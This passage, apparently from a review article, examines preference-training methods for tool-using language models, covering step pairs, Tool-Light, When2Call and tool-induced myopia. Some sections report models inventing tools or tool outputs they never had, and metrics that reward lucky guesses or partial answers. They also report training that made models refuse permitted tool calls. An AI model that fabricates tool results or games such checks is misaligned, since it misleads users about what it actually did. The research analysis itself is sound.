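Researchers later found a similar pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the measure, pass@n, which gives credit for any right answer, even one that follows from bad reasoning. Lucky guesses become more likely with more attempts. A model that guesses the right answer one time in 20 will find it within 16 attempts 56%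 of the time. When an attempt counted only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, the trained models did better at every number of attempts.

This objection could apply to M-DPO too. If the SFT model's successes at 16 attempts include more lucky answers than the trained model's, the equal scores hide a real improvement in reasoning. Training on answers could also have had the opposite effect and made lucky methods more common. Xiong and colleagues checked only the answers, so their results don't show whether either happened.

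### Pairs that share a beginning

Two independent attempts at a problem can differ from the first sentence onwards, so labelling one correct and the other incorrect doesn't show where the incorrect one failed. A pair with the same beginning but different next steps locates the failure more precisely.

Chen and colleagues extracted such pairs from ToolBench, a collection of searches in which ChatGPT answered requests using real web APIs, such as services for product data or videos. ChatGPT made one call after another, and when it got stuck, it returned to an earlier point and tried something else. Each search therefore forms a tree with a successful path and abandoned branches. An earlier model, ToolLLaMA, had learned only from the successful paths.

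In the example tree that Chen and colleagues draw, one path succeeds and four fail. Their method follows the successful path and, at each branching point, pairs the step on that path with each alternative that led only to failure. ChatGPT had tried two such alternatives at the first branching point and one at the second, which gives three pairs. Pairing the successful path with each failed one would instead give four pairs of whole solutions.

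One pair starts with a request for the details, reviews and offers for a phone charger. The model has already fetched the details and the reviews. In the chosen step it fetches the offers, and in the rejected step it fetches the details again. This small mistake would be hard to see among the many other differences between two whole solutions.

Chen and colleagues got 69,393 pairs from the trees but used only 8,202 of them, after SFT on 11,142 examples. Larger training sets sometimes made the model worse, and they suspect overfitting. In the scenario that combined tools from different categories, a version trained on about 41,000 pairs and 44,000 SFT examples passed 36% of the tests, compared with 61% for the final model, TP-LLaMA.

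TP-LLaMA, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, passed 65% of the tests on average, compared with 53% for the same model after SFT alone. ChatGPT, as judge, preferred TP-LLaMA's solutions to a set of reference solutions 65% of the time, compared with 61% for the SFT model's. TP-LLaMA also needed fewer steps to finish a search, averaging 22.6 compared with 32.1 for the SFT model, as one would expect if it had learned to avoid useless branches.

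The 12-point gain in the pass rate is probably too high, because a test counted as passed if the model finished with an answer that contained no apology or similar phrase, whether or not the answer was right. Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a newer definition of a pass, in which a GPT model judges whether the answer resolves the request. The gain over SFT fell to 7 points with one version of the judge and 3 points with another. They suggest that the gaps narrowed because TP-LLaMA tends to give a partial answer where other models give up, which the original measure rewarded, and because limits on API access removed many of the complex tests on which it does best.

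The labels can also be wrong, because a sensible step counts as rejected if ChatGPT made a mistake later on that branch or the API was out of service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the trees.

### Testing alternatives from the same point

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates the branches deliberately. Its model works in simulated applications, where it might read a note about a phone call and update a reminder to match. Like TP-LLaMA, it uses general tools rather than a code interpreter. The simulation can return to any earlier state, and a program checks whether each task's final result meets every requirement.

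The SFT model first makes one complete attempt, always choosing its most likely next token. At up to ten points along this attempt, the system restores the state of the application and samples two alternative decisions. After each alternative, the model again chooses its most likely next token until the task ends. If one decision at a point leads to success and another to failure, the two form a pair. DPO trains only on the text of those two decisions, and the rest of each attempt serves only to label them.

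Only the decision is random, so a difference in outcome comes from that decision and what the model does after it. This is fairer than comparing two searches that happened to end differently. But each decision has only one continuation, so a good decision can be labelled as rejected if the model makes a mistake later.

Yuan and colleagues collected 1,150 pairs, far fewer than the 30,395 example solutions in their SFT data. The table shows their 30-billion-parameter model's percentage scores on three tool-use benchmarks.

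| Training | τ²-bench | BFCL v4 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| SFT | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, and DPO added 2 to 3 points. The gains from DPO amount to a fairly small number of tasks: a net 7 out of 114 in the retail part of τ²-bench (the telecom part did not change), 17 out of 800 on BFCL and 3 out of 89 on MCP-Atlas. On BFCL, 16 of the 17 came from tasks in which the user had left out a necessary detail, while results on tasks with a missing function got slightly worse. It is encouraging that training on so few pairs improved results on all three benchmarks, but the gain on MCP-Atlas alone could easily be chance. It would also be useful to know how well training on 1,150 pairs of whole attempts would have worked instead.

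This procedure should transfer well to mathematics with code. A Python session is easy to restore by rerunning the earlier programs, since most mathematical code gives the same output each time. A step could then be the choice between running another program and deriving a result by hand.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) uses a much simpler way to make step pairs, which needs no continuations. It takes correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems and creates rejected steps by replacing the digits in a correct step with random ones. Training on these pairs raised the GSM8K accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter model without tools from 55.4% after SFT to 58.9%. This training seems less useful for a tool-augmented model, because it teaches the model to avoid wrong numbers and the interpreter already does most of the arithmetic.

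### Ranking solutions that are all correct

Every method described so far needs a correct and an incorrect solution for each pair. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (Jiao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) also pairs correct solutions with each other. Its models use no external tools, and its main tests are multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can easily choose the right option through bad reasoning.

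They first estimate how promising each step is by counting how many completions from that point reach the right answer. Doing this for every solution would take a lot of compute, so they do it for about a tenth of the questions in LogiQA-v2, their main dataset, and train a process reward model to predict the result for the rest. A step's score is the predicted probability that at least two completions would succeed, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores.

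The training set contains the usual pairs of right and wrong solutions, plus pairs of right solutions whose scores differ by more than a set margin. On LogiQA-v2, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 45.5% after SFT, 53.1% after DPO on the usual pairs, and 55.5% after DPO with the extra pairs added. On ReClor, another set of logic questions, which the model had not trained on, it scored 53.4%, 60.4% and 61.7%.

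The choice of margin matters a great deal, as a separate test on LogiQA-v2 shows.

| Margin | Extra pairs | Share of all pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pairs | 0 | 0% | 54.4 |
| 0.7 | 14,678 | 9.9% | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 27,682 | 17.2% | 55.5 |
| 0.3 | 46,318 | 25.8% | 50.4 |

With a margin of 0.3, the extra pairs lowered accuracy. Jiao and colleagues explain that a low margin lets in more pairs in which the worse solution has the higher score. The best margin, 0.5, adds only 1.1 points here, because the model without extra pairs scores 54.4% in this test, compared with 53.1% in the main results. With 1,572 test questions, the loss at 0.3 is more convincing than the gain at 0.5.

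In mathematics, the extra pairs made little difference. They raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 50.6% to 52.8% on GSM8K but lowered it from 16.0% to 15.7% on MATH. For DeepSeekMath, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, both scores changed by at most half a point.

Jiao and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' arguments on 261 logic questions that the models trained with and without the extra pairs had both answered correctly. GPT-4 rated the solution from the model with the extra pairs better overall on 67.8% of the questions, more reasonable on 52.5% and more concise on nearly 60%. By this measure, the extra pairs improved the arguments, in large part by making them more concise.

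The scoring formula multiplies the step scores, so it favours shorter solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with 10 steps scores 0.60 and one with 20 steps scores 0.36. This helps when the additional steps are padding, as they often were in these logic solutions, but it would be unhelpful on the six-integers problem. Adding the proof that n ≤ 6 to a bare search adds a few more steps with scores below 1, so the complete solution would usually score lower than the incomplete one.

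### Credit and cost

The main advantage of step pairs is in credit assignment, or working out which part of a solution is responsible for the result. With M-DPO, a wrong sign at the end of a solution of up to 2,048 tokens also counts against the good plan and correct program before it. The method relies on averaging over thousands of pairs, in which good plans should appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. In the pairs of Yuan and colleagues, the label applies to much less text, because the two decisions average about 70 tokens each and follow a shared history of about 3,300 tokens.

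Individual steps are harder to label than whole solutions. A whole solution can be labelled by checking its answer, but a step has no answer of its own, so its label has to come from what happens after it.

The amounts of sampling are hard to compare exactly. Xiong and colleagues generated about 600,000 attempts per round to get 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, or 30 to 40 attempts per pair, though their results suggest that 12 attempts per problem would have worked nearly as well. Yuan and colleagues needed at most 21 completed attempts per task, which could give up to ten pairs. Many decision points give none, however, because the three decisions tried there all succeed or all fail. Chen and colleagues sampled nothing new because they took their pairs from searches that others had already run.

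Jiao and colleagues sampled 10 solutions per question and got about 13 pairs per question, because a solution could appear in more than one pair. They also needed compute for the completions and the reward model. Even so, they report that each of their DPO runs took under 16 hours on four GPUs, while reinforcement learning with the same rewards took over 40 hours.

No study here uses a code interpreter to compare whole-solution pairs with step pairs on the same mathematical problems. Chen and colleagues argue that whole-solution pairs would generalise poorly, but their experiments compare step pairs with SFT. Xiong and colleagues note that their loss also works for solutions that share a beginning, but leave combining the two to future work.

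### When a lucky search beats a better argument

Answer-based labels can also favour the solution with weaker reasoning, and more sampling cannot fix this. Suppose one attempt at the six-integers problem runs the search up to 1,000 and states the three sets. Another proves that n ≤ 6 and checks the six cases by hand, but writes {2, …, 8} instead of {2, …, 7} in the final line. Only the search has the right answer, so it becomes the chosen solution. M-DPO then makes the bare search more likely and the proof, including its correct bound, less likely.

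How much this matters depends on how often each approach gets the answer right. Suppose 18 of the 30 attempts are bare searches, 15 of them right, and 12 are hand-checked proofs, 6 of them right. Pairing each of the 21 right attempts with each of the 9 wrong ones gives 189 possible pairs. In 90 of these, the search is right and the proof is wrong. In 18, the proof is right and the search is wrong. The other 81 compare two searches or two proofs. A random pair is therefore five times as likely to favour the search as the proof. If the two approaches were equally accurate, a pair would be equally likely to favour either. Training on answers favours the more accurate approach, which is often code rather than working by hand.

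This bias probably did little harm in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, because most GSM8K and MATH problems require a value, and computation is often a good way to find it. The bias is more serious on problems like those in PyMath, where computation gives the answer but not the reason for it.

Two correct attempts don't form a pair, so a model that solves the problem both with and without the bound gets no signal about which is better. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare two correct solutions or two incorrect ones, and suggest using a process reward model or feedback from another AI model.

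Step pairs have the same limitation. After the program prints `[1, 2, 6]`, the model could state the answer at once or prove the bound first. Both continuations end in the right answer, so the method of Yuan and colleagues would not produce a pair. If the attempted proof sometimes contains a mistake that changes the answer, the resulting pair would train the model to stop early. Yuan and colleagues' checking programs can test how the model did the task as well as how it ended, such as whether it obeyed a policy or did things in the right order. A mathematical equivalent might require a proof that the list is complete, but a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary prose.

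Scores based on completions don't solve the problem either, because once the three values have been written, nearly every completion will succeed, whether or not it contains a proof.

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) use a judge model to read each solution and give it a score between 0 and 1 that combines correctness, efficiency and coherence. A solution with sound reasoning and a small arithmetic error gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets about 0.2. An answer check would reject both. The score can also separate two solutions with the same answer. The models in this study solved mathematical problems without a code interpreter, and their accuracy rose by up to 6.6 points on benchmarks similar to the training data.

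A graded score would only partly help with a sound argument that ends in a slip. The judge consistently gave correctness the most weight, and the scores correlated strongly with whether the solution was correct (r = 0.85). A bare search that finds all three sets might therefore still score higher than the proof with the wrong final line.

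## Pairs that teach when to call a tool

Answer-based pairs don't directly teach a model when running code is worthwhile. Other researchers have built training data to teach that decision. Some label solutions with fewer tool calls as preferred, and others label an honest refusal as preferred when the model has no suitable tool.

### Bad calls and bad arguments

On the six-integers problem, a model that runs Python to multiply 15 by 3 calls the tool too often. A model that calls it too rarely might work through all 45 equations by hand and make a mistake in one. A model that has no interpreter but writes that it searched up to 1,000 and found n = 1, 2 and 6 has invented a call. All these models made a bad decision about calling. In tool-induced myopia, by contrast, the model runs a sensible search but mistakenly stops at its output, and removing the call would not supply the missing proof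 that n ≤ 6.

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's tool overuse rate as α × β, where α is the share of questions that the model can answer without tools and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the rate was 66.2%. The model solved about 82% of the questions without tools, so it must have called a tool on roughly 80% of those questions.

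Whether a call is needless therefore depends on the model as well as the question. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) builds a benchmark on the same idea. Models usually solve its easy tasks without tools but almost never its hard ones, so the easy tasks test for needless calls and the hard ones for missing calls. Under both approaches, running code to confirm a result counts as overuse if the model can usually solve the problem alone, even if such checks occasionally catch an error.

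### How Tool-Light builds its pairs

*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) presents Tool-Light, a method for training a model to use a code interpreter and a search engine. It is meant to correct models that call tools too often or too rarely.

Tool-Light starts from an observation about entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. Entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The team ran Search-R1, an existing search model, ten times on each question in a set. After each search result, entropy rose, fluctuated, and then dropped sharply before the next call. Attempts with fewer calls tended to have lower entropy, and the difference grew as the attempts went on. Tool-Light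 therefore treats low entropy as a sign that a solution uses fewer tool calls, for code as well as search, although this experiment covered only search.

Chen, Dong and Dou first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions from an earlier project, Tool-Star. They also had the original Qwen model answer the same questions without tools, and kept only the questions it got wrong for preference training. Few tool calls on these questions are unnecessary by the definition in *SMART*, so the pairs can teach the model to make fewer calls per question but little about when to answer without any.

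The fine-tuned model then attempts each question several times. Some attempts are independent, and others branch off from a main attempt:

1. The program divides the main attempt into steps, with a new step after each tool result.
2. For each step, it averages the entropy over the first 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens and keeps the highest average. If the averages are 0.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the possible branching point is after token 20.
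3. It selects the steps with the highest values and samples several new continuations from their branching points.

Continuations from an uncertain point are more likely to differ, and sharing a beginning reduces computation. In the ideal case, the computation for m attempts of n tokens each grows with n log m instead of mn. Yuan and colleagues also branched from a main attempt, but they trained only on the decision at the branch, whereas Tool-Light trains on whole trajectories.

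In the first round of DPO, the chosen solution from a branched set is the correct one with the fewest tool calls and the lowest entropy. The rejected solution is an incorrect one with more calls. If no attempt is correct, the example from the SFT data is the chosen solution. For independent attempts, the chosen solution is the shortest correct one, and the rejected solution is a longer incorrect one. Hard questions, which the model usually fails, supply twice as many pairs as easy ones.

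In later rounds, the newly trained model makes new attempts, and the rules for choosing pairs depend on how well it does on each question. A question now counts as hard if the model has fewer than half as many correct attempts as incorrect ones. For easy questions, a correct solution with few tool calls and low entropy is preferred over the incorrect one with the most calls. For hard questions, the longest correct solution is preferred over the shortest incorrect one.

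The first round trains the model towards short solutions with few calls, which could make it stop too early on difficult questions. The rule for hard questions favours longer solutions and is meant to teach the model to make the calls it needs. But a long solution may contain few calls, and its extra length may be padding.

### The rules applied to seven attempts

Suppose the six-integers problem asks only for the number of such runs, which is 3, and a model makes these seven invented attempts. Attempt A also has the lowest entropy of the correct attempts.

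| Attempt | What it does | Answer | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches up to 1,000 and counts the results | Right | 1 | 300 |
| B | Proves n ≤ 6, and checks the algebra and the six cases by program | Right | 3 | 1,100 |
| C | Solves one equation by hand and stops | Wrong | 0 | 200 |
| D | Searches with a program that omits some pairings | Wrong | 2 | 450 |
| E | Repairs a faulty program and misreads its output | Wrong | 3 | 900 |
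| F | Keeps extending the search and never answers | Wrong | 4 | 1,500 |
| G | Proves n ≤ 6 but misses a case when checking by hand | Wrong | 0 | 600 |

Under the first-round rule for branched attempts, A is chosen and D, E or F can be rejected. The rule for independent attempts also allows G to be rejected in favour of A, because G is longer. Pairing A with G would train the model to prefer a bare search to a proof with one mistake.

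With two correct attempts and five incorrect ones, the question would count as hard in a later round, so the pair would be B over C. If the model had found the question easy, the later rule would have given the pair A over F.

B, the best argument of the seven, becomes the chosen solution only under the rule for hard questions, and only because it is long. A bare search followed by three pages of pointless checks would have been chosen instead. A and B are never paired, since both are correct and every rejected solution is wrong. The pairs therefore never isolate the number of calls, because the two solutions in a pair always differ in correctness too.

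### Two measures of tool use

Chen, Dong and Dou define efficiency as the average of Mᵢ/Tᵢ, where Mᵢ is the model's score on question i and Tᵢ is its number of calls. A correct answer with one call scores 1, a correct answer with four calls scores 0.25, and a wrong answer scores 0. Attempt A would score 1 and attempt B only 0.33. The formula is undefined for a solution with no calls, even though that solution uses the tool least.

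The paper's second measure, necessity, is meant to detect calling too rarely. It compares several trained models on the same questions. For each question, it counts the models that made more calls than the one being scored but were wrong, and subtracts the number that made fewer calls but were right. It then averages the results over all questions and rescales them so that the lowest model scores 0 and the highest scores 1.

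As printed, this formula cannot penalise a method for calling tools too rarely. Suppose method X makes no calls and is wrong, Y makes two calls and is right, and Z makes four calls and is wrong. Before rescaling, X and Y both score 1, because Z made more calls than either and was wrong, and Z scores −1. X needed a tool and didn't use one, but it ties with Y because a method's score doesn't depend on whether its own answer was right. Making fewer calls can only raise the score, so a model that never called a tool would do as well as possible. The printed definition may contain a mistake, but as it stands, necessity is a second measure of restraint.

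### What the training changed

Tool-Light averaged 58.0% over ten datasets, compared with 56.6% for Tool-Star. Six of the datasets are mathematical and four require looking up facts. The gain was about 1.4 points in each group.

Tool-Star as published includes reinforcement learning, but its listed scores are identical to those of Tool-Light's own model after SFT on all ten datasets. The 1.4-point gain therefore seems to measure what DPO added to SFT, not an advantage over the full Tool-Star method. The gain is also small for these tests. Each AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, and Tool-Light solved one more problem than the SFT model on the 2024 exam and one fewer on the 2025 exam.

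Chen, Dong and Dou re-created two other baselines, ToRL and ReTool, by fine-tuning Qwen to imitate solutions from the original reinforcement-learning models. The comparison therefore does not show how DPO would fare against reinforcement learning itself. On mathematics alone, the re-created ToRL averaged 63.4% and Tool-Light 63.8%. Most of Tool-Light's overall lead comes from questions that need search, which ToRL was not trained to use.

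The first DPO round raised the average from 56.6% to 57.4%. The table shows the effects of the later rounds and of replacing either side of the pairs with randomly selected examples.

| Later rounds | Average score | Efficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 2, random chosen examples | 53.6 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
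| 2, random rejected examples | 53.9 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The second round added almost nothing to the score, and from the third round onwards the model did worse than after SFT alone. Chen, Dong and Dou suggest that useful pairs ran out and the model overfitted. Between the second and fifth rounds, the score fell by 7% and efficiency by 18%, so the model probably made more calls per correct answer. The rule that favours the longest solution on hard questions may have contributed.

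Picking the chosen examples at random lowered the score by 4.4 points, and picking the rejected ones at random lowered it by 4.1. Both changes left the model below its SFT score. The researchers conclude that a clear difference between the two sides of a pair matters. It is unclear whether the random examples were drawn from all the attempts. If they were, some chosen solutions would have been wrong, and this alone could explain the loss. Efficiency fell by no more than the score did in either test, so there is little sign that the careful selection rules reduced tool calls compared with random selection.

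### Whether to call at all

Qian and colleagues use worked examples instead of preference pairs to reduce needless tool calls. GPT-4o split each training problem into steps and marked which ones needed a tool, using the source data as a guide. It solved the other steps in text and wrote a reason for each decision. In the maths portion, adapted from MATH, 13% of the steps use a tool. The team then fine-tuned five models to imitate these solutions.

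On average across mathematics, current facts and questions about a user's intentions, the models made 24% fewer calls and performed 37% better. Calls fell by about two thirds on the mathematical problems, but four of the five models made more calls than before on questions about intentions. The table shows accuracy on the 400 mathematical test problems, with the average number of calls per problem in brackets.

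| Model | No tools | Tools, before training | Tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.25 | 13.25 (3.90) | 22.75 (0.60) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.00 | 51.00 (1.93) | 54.75 (0.88) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47.00 | 46.00 (2.35) | 49.50 (0.82) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 72.25 | 76.00 (1.55) | 69.75 (0.79) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.00 | 67.50 (3.53) | 72.50 (0.94) |

Before training, access to tools made four of the models slightly less accurate, and all four improved when they called tools less often. Tools had helped Mistral Small, but after training it did worse than it had without them. With 400 problems, a loss of 6 points could partly be chance, but the pattern makes sense because GPT-4o's labels were the same for every model and so could not reflect what each one was able to do alone.

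Llama 3.1 8B more than halved its calls, yet its overuse rate on these problems barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The rate counts a problem as overuse whether the model makes one needless call or five, so training cut the number of calls per problem without making the model much better at identifying problems that needed none. Qian and colleagues found that the trained models still ran code for simple arithmetic such as 30 × 40 / 2 to check the result.

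In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) use preference pairs. The model can respond to each request in four ways: answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't help. Every question requires a tool, so a direct answer is always a fabrication. The chosen response is the right type, and the rejected one is a wrong type selected at random. To keep the model from becoming too cautious, they also added pairs in which the chosen response is a correct call and the rejected one is the same call with an error, such as a wrong value or a missing parameter.

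They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO. The table gives percentages for the larger model. The last two columns come from BFCL, an existing tool-calling benchmark.

| Training | Right type of response | Calls a tool when none exists | Correct call when a tool fits | No call when none fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on existing data | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
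| SFT with When2Call data added | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| SFT on existing data, then RPO | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Adding the new examples to SFT made the 8-billion-parameter model too reluctant to call tools, and its rate of correct calls fell by 4.7 points. RPO avoided this loss, and in the smaller model it reduced the loss from 6.2 to 3.9 points. Part of RPO's advantage may come from the data, because the SFT version had no damaged calls to learn from.

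Ross and colleagues deliberately filtered out mathematics. They point out that a model can often do a calculation without help, and that calling a tool then improves accuracy but takes more time and computation. Someone building a preference pair for such a problem has to decide how much extra time and computation a more reliable answer is worth.

### Honesty about missing tools

A model that is very good at using tools can still invent ones it doesn't have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with requests that need a specific tool, such as looking up a restaurant's address. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. A judge model counted a response as a hallucination if it claimed to use a missing tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

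Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 34.8% of requests when it had no tools and 54.7% when it had an irrelevant tool. After reinforcement learning taught it to reason before calling tools, the rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. The same training without the reasoning step raised them only to 41.4% and 63.6%. Even reinforcement learning on GSM8K without tools made hallucinations more common.

Yin and colleagues then trained the reasoning model with DPO on two kinds of pair. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it and the rejected one refused to answer. The second kind was meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

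| Model | Hallucinations, no tools (%) | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

DPO worked far better than the instruction. It removed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucinations, but also about half of the reward gain on tasks where the right tools were available. The model still invented tools more often than it had before reinforcement learning.

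Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO experiment can't establish that. A different balance of the two kinds of pair might weaken the trade-off, and the 8-billion-parameter model in *When2Call* became more honest without losing any accuracy on correct calls. Its pairs also taught it to tell correct calls from nearly correct ones, though it started from SFT rather than reinforcement learning. It would also be useful to compare the DPO model with an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. If a checkpoint with a reward of 0.34 hallucinated about as often, the preference training would have achieved little more than stopping reinforcement learning earlier.

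When a model uses a code interpreter, reporting on a program that never ran is the equivalent of inventing a tool. Pairs of this kind could teach a model not to do this. They would not affect a bare search on the six-integers problem, where the program ran and the model reported its output correctly.

### Do fewer calls mean better reasoning?

Chen, Dong and Dou give two of Tool-Light's solutions as examples of good tool use. In one, the model has to find how many integers t have a square root between 2 and 3.5. It lists all eight, from 5 to 12, then runs Python to count them. Tool-Star's solution makes two calls, so Tool-Light's counts as more efficient, but Tool-Light's single call was also unnecessary.

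In the other example, an AIME problem, z can be any complex number of absolute value 4, and the task is to find how large the real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z can be. Tool-Light's program tries 1,000 evenly spaced angles for z and finds a maximum of 539.998, and the model correctly answers 540. Tool-Star's solution makes no tool call. It reduces the problem to maximising a cos θ + b sin θ, whose maximum is √(a² + b²), but gets b wrong and answers 594.

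With the right numbers, the expression is 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, and √(324² + 432²) is exactly 540. Tool-Light was right to call the interpreter, and did so only once. But its answer comes from rounding the result of a numerical search, which is close to a textbook case of tool-induced myopia. Tool-Star's solution contains the idea that proves the answer, but Tool-Light's search scores better on both accuracy and efficiency.

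Fewer calls do not guarantee better answers. When the team increased the share of independent attempts relative to branched ones in the training data, both accuracy and the average number of calls rose. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained three models on examples that included more checking of intermediate results and revising of failed attempts in code, and two of the models became more accurate. The researchers measured kinds of behaviour, not numbers of calls, but a model that checks its work in code will often need an extra call.

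Training a model to make fewer calls would not necessarily strengthen its arguments, even though Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found weaker arguments in solutions with more calls. The model could make fewer calls by replacing one with a derivation, or by dropping a useful check and keeping the unsupported conclusion. The measures in these studies cannot distinguish the two changes, because they depend only on the final answer, the number of calls or the type of response. Researchers would have to compare the arguments before and after training, on problems that both versions of the model solve, and the preference pairs would probably have to reward the better argument directly.

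## Pairs of correct solutions that differ in reasoning

Checking the final answer can't show which of two correct solutions is better reasoned. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues therefore take a correct solution by GPT-4.1 and have the same model remove some of the reasoning, leaving the code, its output and the answer unchanged. The original becomes the chosen solution and the edited copy the rejected one, so nobody has to judge which is better.

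### From one solution to a pair

The problems come from the part of PyMath reserved for training. The researchers build each pair in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 solves the problem with the code interpreter. Directly after the problem statement, the software inserts one sentence, worded as if the model had written it. The sentence is an instruction to "treat code snippets and their execution results only as helpful hints" and to "derive the solution through mathematical reasoning". The result is the chosen solution.
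2. The researchers select the two longest spans of text that directly follow a block of code. Long spans usually contain more reasoning, so there is more to remove.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrites one of these spans so that it relies too heavily on the output and skips some of the derivation. It writes two versions of each span at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some variety in the wording.
4. The researchers discard any version that changes an intermediate or final result. They train only on pairs in which both solutions reach the correct answer.

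One chosen solution can therefore supply up to four pairs.

The rewriting prompt requires GPT-4.1 to leave the code and its outputs unchanged, cut algebraic and logical steps, present its conclusions as results of the computation, and still continue to the final answer. The prompt also includes suggested phrases, such as "a straightforward numerical check shows that" and "the computation suggests".

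As an invented example, take the problem of finding the smallest value of x + 4/x² for positive x. Both solutions run this program, which tries 1,000 values of x:

```python
xs = [k / 100 for k in range(1, 1001)]
print(min((x + 4 / x**2, x) for x in xs))
```

Both receive the output `(3.0, 2.0)`, meaning a value of 3 at x = 2. The chosen solution continues:

> The search suggests a minimum of 3 at x = 2. To prove it, we can write the expression as x/2 + x/2 + 4/x². These three terms multiply to 1, so by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means their sum is at least 3. They are equal only when x³ = 8, so the minimum is 3, at x = 2.

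The rejected solution continues:

> In a numerical check, the expression equals 3 at x = 2 and is larger at every other value tested. The minimum is 3, at x = 2.

Every statement in the rejected solution is true. But the program tried only values from 0.01 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and the solution gives no reason to rule out a smaller result between those steps or above 10.

### Why both answers have to be correct

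Preference pairs labelled by whether the answer is correct favour whatever tends to go with correct answers, which is often a bare search. A search has no such advantage when both answers are correct. Both solutions also contain the same program, so the pair does not reward better code or a better decision about whether to run it. The solutions differ only in how the model uses the program's output, which is where tool-induced myopia occurs.

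Restricting the pairs to correct answers leaves out every problem that GPT-4.1 fails to solve under the instruction. These are presumably the harder problems, from which a model may have the most to learn about constructing an argument.

A correct answer also does not guarantee that the chosen solution is sound. On the inequality problems of Sheng and colleagues, only about one in 16 of GPT-4.1's correct answers had sound steps. Its solutions to the PyMath problems may be better, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not report checking the chosen solutions for errors. In the notes to its code release, Megagon Labs says the generated outputs were "reviewed and refined" but does not explain how.

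Some of the suggested phrases, such as "the computation suggests", are honest descriptions of the evidence. If the rejected solution uses such a phrase and the chosen one contains a faulty proof, the rejected solution gives the reader a better idea of how much is known, and training on the pair would teach the model to present results as proven when they aren't.

### Which text affects the loss

The DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the log-probability of each solution. To see which words affect the loss, we can divide each solution into three parts. The opening, u, contains everything before the edited span, including the program and its output. The edited span is e⁺ in the chosen solution and e⁻ in the rejected one. The remaining text, w, is the same in both.

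Write Δ(text | context) for the change in the log-probability of some text, given what comes before it. The margin is then

β · { [Δ(e⁺|u) − Δ(e⁻|u)] + [Δ(w|u,e⁺) − Δ(w|u,e⁻)] }.

The opening cancels exactly because its words and context are identical in both solutions. The remaining text also has identical words, but it does not cancel because a model's probability for a word depends on everything before it.

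Suppose training has changed the log-probability of the opening by +0.3, the chosen span by +0.9 and the rejected span by −1.1. The remaining text has changed by +0.1 after the chosen span and by −0.3 after the rejected one. The opening's +0.3 cancels because both solutions share it, so with β = 0.5 the margin is 0.5 × (2.0 + 0.4) = 1.2 and the loss is 0.263.

The pairs therefore don't directly train the model to plan better, write a different program or run code less often. The instruction may well have improved the opening of the chosen solution too, but the rejected solution has the same opening. Any change in how the trained model uses code is a side effect of what it learned from the later text.

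When GPT-4.1 damages a span in the middle of a solution, the reasoning after it may still be good. Training then makes that good reasoning less likely after a shortcut, even though a model that has taken a shortcut should reason carefully afterwards. This problem does not arise when the edited span is the last one, because no text follows it.

### Tool outputs in OpenAI's service

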